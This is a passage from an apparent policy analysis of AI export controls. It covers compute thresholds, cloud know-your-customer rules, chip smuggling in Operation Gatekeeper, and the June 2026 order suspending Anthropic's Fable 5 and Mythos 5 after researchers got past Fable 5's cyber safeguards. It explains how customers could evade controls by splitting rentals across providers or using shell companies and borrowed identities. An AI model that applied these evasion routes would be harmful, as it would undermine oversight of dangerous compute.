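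The repeal also leaves some doubt about how to classify weights. The E in 4E091 marks the item as technology, which the deemed-export rule covers. Without that entry, a lawyer could argue that weights are more like object code, which the rule does not cover. The classification matters little for weights that need no license, but it could matter a great deal if the government restricts a particular model. In June 2026 the government restricted two Anthropic models, and it went further than the 2025 rule by treating remote access to them as an export.

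### China's draft list

China was moving toward export controls on AI models while the United States was removing its own. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would therefore need permission to install a restricted model on a server in Singapore, but not to let customers in Singapore use it on a server in Shanghai.

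The AI Diffusion Rule made almost the same distinction, restricting where companies stored the weights but not remote use. Both governments seem to have wanted income and influence from foreign users while keeping control of the model itself.

The American and Chinese rules differ more on open models. China's draft exempts technology already in the public domain and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need approval before first publishing a restricted model. Under the American rule, it could publish without approval. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft already has some effect because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list is in force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of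 Chinese AI* (2026).

### Is training compute the right trigger?

BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. For models of the same design, more training compute generally means better performance. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they can tell months in advance whether a model will need a license. An auditor can check the total against records of chip use without evaluating the model's advice on pathogens. Few companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the rule does not affect the others.

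BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because it predicted that models at this level would make serious attacks considerably easier, and partly because smaller models were already stored around the world, where controls could no longer contain them. It cited no test showing that a particular danger begins at that level.

Some dangerous models may need far less compute. BIS gave the example of a model trained on biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model could stay well below the threshold, while a general chatbot that is poor at biology exceeds it. As training methods improve, developers can also reach the same ability with fewer operations. A finished model may also do better when it gets more time to work on each problem, which doesn't count as training.

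Distillation also makes the rule on synthetic data hard to follow. The rule was a sensible attempt to stop developers from hiding compute in an older model. But a company that copies a competitor's closed model through its API does not know how many operations went into training that model, so it cannot calculate its own total accurately. A company that uses thousands of false accounts to do the copying probably would not try to comply anyway.

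The exemption for weaker closed models would also have let the control loosen over time. If a developer anywhere published the weights of a much stronger model, American companies could have exported, without a license, any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the published one. This makes sense for trade, since a license requirement cannot keep a capability from people who can download it, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because the published model may be more dangerous than anything the rule originally covered.

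Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. A regulator could require developers to report models above a compute threshold, test those models, and impose security conditions based on the results. Specialised models would need a separate, lower threshold. But a developer can fully test a model only after training it, when the weights may already be on servers in several countries. The developer would therefore have to secure every large model as if it were dangerous until the results came in.

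## Know-your-customer rules for data centers and cloud computing

Export controls on chips restrict who may own them, but for years they barely restricted renting. Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants 2,000 H100s, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia needs a license to ship them to Shanghai or to the developer's subsidiary in Singapore. Until November 2026, however, an unrelated data center company in Singapore could import the chips without a license and rent them to the developer over the internet. The developer could then upload its training data, train a model on the chips for three months and download it.

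Export controls did not bar such rentals because, as Wiley recounts, BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity is not an export. That position caused little trouble while cloud customers mostly stored files and ran websites, but it became hard to defend once Chinese developers could rent the chips that the government would not let them buy.

One advantage of renting, for the authorities, is that a cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas American officials can do almost nothing about a chip once it reaches Shanghai. But the provider has to know who the customer is to use that power.

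### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for such checks, an idea borrowed from banking, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would verify their biggest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. Egan and Heim hoped this would alert officials early if a little-known developer was training an unusually capable model. Officials could also limit one customer's computing power without banning chip sales to a whole country. The checks would apply only to customers above a threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed.

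In January 2024, BIS proposed a broader rule covering "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computers over the internet. American providers would have had to collect every foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity and owners, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days about any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

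Donald Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names. Joe Biden added the reports on AI training in his October 2023 order on AI, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure BIS later used for model weights. The reporting requirement lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so BIS could still have finalized the rule on identity checks, but it does not appear to have done so.

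The 2024 proposal applied to American providers and their resellers, so it would not have helped much with the Singaporean data center, where a foreign company rented out its own chips. It would have been more useful against a Chinese customer renting chips in Virginia.

### Guidance, license conditions and a bill

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on how smugglers divert AI chips. Morrison Foerster reports that some of the guidance's red flags concern data centers and cloud providers, such as a site without enough power, cooling or floor space for the chips it has ordered. Checking for this capacity is a good test because a large AI data center is difficult to fake. Two thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, excluding cooling, so an exporter can reasonably ask to see the electricity contract.

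BIS also warned that renting out chips for AI training could fall under existing end-use controls. According to Alvarez & Marsal, these might apply when a provider has reason to know that the access will benefit users in arms-embargoed countries. But the controls mostly concern weapons of mass destruction, military users and military intelligence. A provider whose Chinese tenant was training a shopping assistant could argue that none applied, and the guidance set no threshold for the provider to check against.

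In January 2026, the government became more open to direct sales of some of these chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials previously presumed they would deny licenses to export these chips to China. They now review each application on its merits if the exporter provides certain certifications, several of which concern people who would use the chips remotely.

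The exporter must describe how the Chinese recipient will check its own customers and keep out military users and parties on the Entity List. It must also list the intended remote users that are located in, or ultimately owned from, China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass the weights of models trained on those chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission, or let a prohibited party use those models remotely. BIS attached this condition on model weights to a chip license ten months before it repealed the separate control on weights.

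An American exporter will struggle to verify who uses its chips remotely in a Chinese data center. BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test chip samples from every shipment, but there is no comparable independent evidence about the tenants, because the list of remote users comes from the recipient or another party to the sale. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications, but its officials can hardly monitor what a tenant in Shanghai runs. The policy may also have had little effect in its first months. In April 2026, Alvarez & Marsal reported that it was unclear whether any H200s had shipped, since China must also approve the imports.

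Oddly, the policy gave exporters a chance of getting a license to send H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai, but kept a presumption of denial for shipments to the same company's data center in Singapore.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export control statute to foreigners' remote use of controlled computing equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the bill covers only remote use that presents a serious national security or foreign policy risk. It would let BIS regulate the rental of that equipment directly. BIS did not wait for that power and in November regulated the chips that data centers receive.

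### The rule in force since November 2026

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR, in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. According to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, there are more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

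The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, and BIS applies it to data centers "wherever located". It covers a data center in Norway that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's London office, but not one in Norway that rents 50,000 to a Norwegian company. Johnson mistakenly describes the rule as covering data centers located in the embargoed countries.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as elsewhere in export law, and the customer's access can be direct or indirect. Officials will review license applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for shipping chips to a Chinese company's own foreign data center. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for a shopping site or videos for a social network, because it considers them less dangerous.

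An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several linked buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the buildings may be in different cities. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That might lawfully keep a site below the threshold, though the customers would have as many chips as before.

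Changes in how chips are used after purchase are the hardest part for operators. Suppose a company in Frankfurt buys 2,000 H100s for German customers, and a year later a Chinese carmaker asks to rent 900 of them. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country. The Frankfurt company therefore needs a license before it signs the lease, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The American exporter has done nothing wrong unless it knew at the time of the sale that such a change would happen.

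Foreign manufacturers do not get their usual exemption for small amounts of American content. A server built in Taiwan around covered American chips is still subject to the control when someone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

Data centers that served such customers before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. The restrictions would affect future chip purchases, so they should worry a company that plans to expand more than one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier deployments. An operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions can reasonably argue that it broke no rule.

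BIS published the control as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately. BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centers, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

Politicians who wanted tighter controls welcomed the rule. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that China had exploited such loopholes for years. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," the fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Companies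 will still take their questions and applications to BIS, whose staff must interpret a rule that BIS did not write.

### How many chips reach the threshold

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes 760 H100s to cross the 12,000,000 threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes 334.

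| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 760 |
| A chip at the January 2026 limit for China | 21,000 | 572 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 |

Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks of 72. At 36,000 TPP per chip, a customer would cross the threshold with its fifth rack, and five racks fit easily in one room. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, customers will be able to rent fewer chips of each new generation without a license, although the total computing power allowed will stay the same.

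The threshold is low compared with what the most advanced models need. It equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second at full speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a typical rate, it performs about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A developer could still use 760 H100s to, for example, fine-tune a large published model, train a specialised biological model or run a chatbot for many thousands of users. BIS seems to have wanted to cover these uses too, since it says the control concerns both training and running advanced models.

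Under the repealed AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could send each recipient in most countries chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half as high, but it applies only to computing for companies from the embargoed countries and Macau, whereas the old allowance was for buyers elsewhere.

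TPP measures how fast chips can compute, so a threshold based on it ignores how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon apparently exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years stays below it despite getting far more computing. A limit on total operations would track a model's training more closely, but it would be harder to apply in advance, because an exporter must decide on the day of the sale without knowing how long future tenants will stay.

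### Developers as tenants, owners and sellers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so providers will often run these checks on them. A provider will ask where the developer has its headquarters, who owns it, and whether anyone else will use the capacity. An American developer can answer the first two easily, but the third takes more thought because of the words "direct or indirect". If a developer rents a cluster in Frankfurt and reserves 800 of its H100s to fine-tune models for a Chinese carmaker, the provider is arguably supplying the carmaker.

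Ordinary API traffic is harder to classify because thousands of customers share the same chips, and no customer has a fixed number of them. Alvarez & Marsal, writing before the November rule, considered any API access for foreigners in countries of concern a potential compliance event. The firm sells compliance advice, and its view goes beyond BIS's older position on remotely hosted software. But a Chinese-owned business with enough traffic to keep 760 H100s busy around the clock would get much the same thing as a tenant. Anthropic faces less risk here than most developers because its ownership policy already excludes majority-Chinese-owned customers.

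A developer that owns a data center abroad must satisfy its chip supplier before delivery and then control how the capacity is used for as long as it holds the chips. The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply to American-owned companies if the exporter files reports. The larger risk comes after delivery, when a developer whose new model needs fewer chips than expected may want to rent out the spare ones. A finance manager could sign that lease without realising that it counts as a transfer under export law, so trade compliance staff would have to approve leases as well as purchases.

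A developer that sells computing power needs to keep a running total of what it rents to Chinese customers. Suppose it rents 300 H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese bank and 250 B200s in Dublin to a Hong Kong games company, which also counts as Chinese. The bank's chips provide 4.7 million TPP and the games company's 9 million. Each figure is below the threshold, but together they come to 13.7 million. If the two sites are linked, a cautious seller would add the figures and apply for a license, because the threshold is for "aggregate" performance. The sales software should block any reservation that would take the total above 12 million until a compliance analyst clears it.

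The seller also needs contracts that let it act on what it learns. Morrison Foerster recommends audit rights, clear grounds for suspending service, and a duty on customers to cooperate with official checks on their use of the equipment. These terms matter most with resellers, which may divide a large block of chips among tenants the seller doesn't know about.

The exemption for recommender systems creates a separate problem. A Chinese video company might honestly rent 3,000 H100s to improve its recommendations and later use them at night to train a language model. Checking the company's name, owners and address would not reveal the change, so the provider would need some information about how the chips were being used.

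### What a computing provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, argues that cloud providers should secure their equipment, keep records, verify some of what customers say about their work, and cut off customers that break the rules. Its main technical claim is that information most providers already hold can show roughly what type of work a customer is doing and how much computing it has used, without the provider reading the customer's data.

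A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has performed almost entirely from its billing records. A customer that uses 5,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of their full 16-bit speed performs about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider can also infer the type of work from how the chips are used. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and stay busy for weeks. When a system answers users' questions, the work is split into many small jobs, and the load varies with the time of day.

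The November 2026 rule uses much less of this information. It sorts large customers by their headquarters and, apart from the recommender exemption, does not consider what they run. BIS cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons for the control, but under the rule it would never learn of a European start-up training a dangerous biological model on 5,000 H100s. Egan and Heim's scheme might have flagged that customer. The 2024 proposal would have flagged it only if the start-up had rented from an American provider and its model had looked useful for cyberattacks.

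Customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. The size and timing of a training run are commercial secrets, and several of the largest cloud companies build competing models. A database of every foreign customer's identity and payment details would also be a target for thieves and foreign governments. Heim and colleagues tried to limit these risks by relying on information that providers already have. Inspecting customers' code or data would reveal more, but few companies would accept it, and many would move to a provider outside American jurisdiction.

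The cost of checking customers depends on where the government sets the threshold. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on every foreign account, including a student's $5 server. The November rule applies to much larger contracts. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year. A provider can easily afford several days of research on a customer of that size, and its sales staff have probably met the customer in person. It still has to check that smaller accounts aren't secretly controlled by the same customer.

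Customers can also divide their work among providers. Under section 744.24, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without any of the data centers crossing the threshold. The company would then have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold. Training one model across ten sites is slow because the chips have to exchange so much data, though researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. Reinforcement learning is easy to divide because separate sites can run the model's practice attempts and send back only the results. Separate sites can also easily generate synthetic data or answer users' questions. No single provider would see the pattern, but a government office that received reports from all of them might, which is the best argument for reporting customers to the government as well as screening them.

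Shell companies defeat the checks by presenting the provider with a genuine customer whose listed owners are false. Providers can trace ownership only as far as public records go. People can also lend their real identities to others. Alvarez & Marsal describe a case in which three people, one of them an active-duty American soldier, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy after letting overseas workers use their credentials to reach US company networks. Prosecutors believed the workers were North Korean. Every name in the companies' files belonged to a real person who would have passed a sanctions check.

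### Operation Gatekeeper

The same tricks also work on chip sellers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network it accuses of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,300 chips. A data center renting that many H100s to a Chinese company would be at about seven times the new threshold.

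The charges, as summarized by Morrison Foerster, allege that straw purchasers bought chips for hidden customers and told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips went to several American warehouses, where workers replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand. The export papers listed the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". Prosecutors say that the head of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company each conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. Another defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

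A seller that believed its customer was American had no reason to seek an export license, so its trade compliance team may never have seen the order. Clues in the destination, payments and paperwork were spread across different companies. The bank could see payments from China but not what the customer was buying. The freight company had a declaration that listed adapters and may have had no reason to open the boxes. The seller was in the best position to catch the scheme. It could have asked which data center would house several million dollars' worth of chips, which an IT company with no such site would have struggled to answer, and then contacted that data center.

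These checks work only if the seller wants to know who its customers are. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder and then senior vice president of an American technology company with directing the diversion of $2.5 billion in servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the person running the scheme outranked most of the people whose job was to stop it. A compliance officer in that position needs a way to reach the board without going through management.

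Some members of Congress want evidence that does not depend on the seller or the buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 for the Chip Security Act. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the act would require BIS to set up audits of exported chips, regular statements from license holders, and location checks. In a location check, a chip would respond to a signal from a known point, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Location checks could have exposed the Gatekeeper shipments soon after the chips were plugged in. They would not help with the data center in Singapore, because the chips are where the operator said they would be and it is the tenant who is in Shanghai.

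## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, US export law covered data center chips and, nominally, the weights of the largest models, but not the use of a model running on an American server. On 12 June the Commerce Department extended it to the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night, and the controls lasted 18 days.

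### Release and recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with automated filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 uses the same model, its safeguards had to prevent hundreds of millions of people from using those abilities.

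Before Fable 5's release, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly avoids a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

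Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring a license, until further notice, to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

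The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. The requirement applies immediately, without a published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A chip company can comply by cancelling a few orders, but Anthropic's letter covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

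Lutnick apparently understood the consequences. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* reproduces a reporter's account of a conversation that Friday, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that "we can't have the model out". Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to get the models withdrawn.

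### Why Americans lost access too

The letter restricted both exports, which meant sending the model abroad to anyone, and deemed exports, which meant giving a foreign person access to it inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. The table applies the letter's wording to some hypothetical users.

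| User | License needed? |
|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residency, in Texas | No |
| French engineer on a temporary visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office | Yes |
| US citizen working in Paris | Yes, because of the location |
| Canadian customer of an American travel website that uses Fable 5 | Yes |

To sort its users this way, Anthropic would have needed each person's citizenship, immigration status and current location. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and its existing trade controls would not have helped much. Sanctions screening checks for people on a list, ownership screening identifies a company's parent, and an IP address does not show citizenship. Even a passport would not have been enough to determine who could use the model, since the Indian citizen in Texas was free to use it.

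A narrower response would have required different controls for each way of accessing the model. Consumers would have had to prove citizenship or permanent residency, and Anthropic would have had to match each document to the person and check the location of each session. American employers already examine new employees' work authorization documents, so business customers could have assigned accounts only to eligible employees and certified that they had done so. Anthropic would then have needed to turn the model on or off for each account instead of for a customer's whole company.

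API customers are harder to handle because Anthropic never sees the people who use their products. The travel website would have had to check its own users and either block foreigners or attach each user's status to the request. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude through their cloud services, would have needed the same controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider how they would evaluate users' nationality.

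Anthropic's staff were the easiest group to sort, because an employer has their immigration records and controls their permissions. But Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

Errors would also have been expensive, because even honest mistakes count as violations. If 20 million people had passed a quick nationality check and one in a thousand was a foreign person, Anthropic would have committed 20,000 violations, with a maximum civil penalty of about $7.5 billion. A regulator would probably not demand that sum, but a lawyer could hardly have recommended taking the risk.

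Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* describes the alternative of obtaining licenses for all the foreign nationals affected. Anthropic could not do that in one evening, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Even perfect nationality checks would have been a poor remedy for weak safeguards, because they would have let in American criminals while blocking legitimate foreign users such as Canadian nurses. The checks might have kept out some foreign intelligence officers, but probably not those willing to use an American's account.

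### Two accounts of the dispute

Administration officials describe the letter as a last resort. One told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious flaw, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says that the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust.

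Anthropic did not say publicly whether officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable 5. It objected mainly to the evidence. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company thought no developer could yet make a model impossible to trick. It argued that if one narrow finding were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

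After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. It concluded that the researchers had not reached any of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous. It also said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

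Outsiders can check part of this argument, because the other models are publicly available. But the comparison and the summary of CAISI's opinion both come from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own assessment. The comparison shows only that this finding added little to what attackers could already do. On 12 June, three days after the launch, officials might reasonably have worried that someone more determined would get further with the same method.

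Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses more programming requests that are harmless. The repair took less than three weeks. If officials did ask for a short pause first, that speed makes a refusal to pause harder to defend. It also makes a worldwide recall look like a drastic way to get a flaw fixed.

An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic made the government's motives for the order harder to judge. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Neither fact proves that officials acted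 out of hostility, but that suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published a standard and applied it to every developer.

### Security experts and foreign users

On 14 June a group of cybersecurity professionals asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions and commit the government to a new process for assessing AI risk. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later counted more than 120. Their view deserves some weight because people who defend computer systems have strong reasons to fear a model that helps attackers, but they also had an interest in the outcome if they used the models in their own work.

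The order cut off allied governments along with everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order shut out one of the few outside bodies able to judge whether the government's concern was justified. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access weakened allies' cyber capabilities around the world.

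Foreign businesses learned that an American official could end their access without notice. Two days after the shutdown, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya published *Who pulls the plug* (2026) to explain what the shutdown meant for everyone else. A customer in London could do little about the order, because Lutnick had addressed it to Anthropic and only the US government could lift it.

### Whether using a model is an export

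Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One is Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. The section lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

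The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter therefore raised the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but it did not explain what those agencies could do with Fable 5 or how they would get access.

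Both provisions require an export of something the EAR control. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API, so a control on weights would affect few people other than the foreign employees who handle them.

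Individual answers could sometimes count as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so instructions for building controlled hacking software might qualify. An advantage of this theory is that the user plainly receives the answer. It would support a ban on sending certain answers to foreigners, and Anthropic could comply with that ban by using a reliable filter. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, a point the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help make.

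The access theory is the broadest and the hardest to reconcile with BIS's earlier positions. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use as outside export law. Mayer Brown notes that businesses had relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not enough for a release. The technology must be revealed, and Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, design or code.

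The government could answer that a user can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, as Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can laboriously work out source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, because distillation takes a huge number of questions and the letter required a license before a foreigner could ask even one.

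The order's worldwide scope is another problem, because section 744.22 concerns named countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement "without precedent". The government might have argued that Chinese users could reach the models through resellers in any country, but resellers in the United States could have served them too, and the letter left American citizens there free to use the models.

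Critics also pointed to the pending Remote Access Security Act, arguing that the House had little reason to pass it in January if BIS could already regulate remote use. The vote is evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but it doesn't settle whether BIS had that power, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Other laws would not have given the government a much easier route. US sanctions can cover services, and the sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions, exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

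Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the EAR do not cover published software. Harvard Law Review calls this "a plausible out". It seems weaker than the objection about remote access, since Anthropic had sold public access to Fable 5 without publishing the model.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, took some of these arguments to court on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. When the model went offline, the team could not do its work. According to The Next Web, Legion told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

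Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the government had gone beyond what is allowed by the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Even if Legion was right about the meaning of "export", its case would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had acted entirely outside his legal authority.

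The court never decided the case because Legion dropped it after the government lifted the controls, according to Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. Anthropic was not a party to the case and was negotiating with the government throughout. As a result, no court has ruled on whether giving a foreigner access to a model through an API is an export.

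### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to "their foreign national employees", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved customers as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

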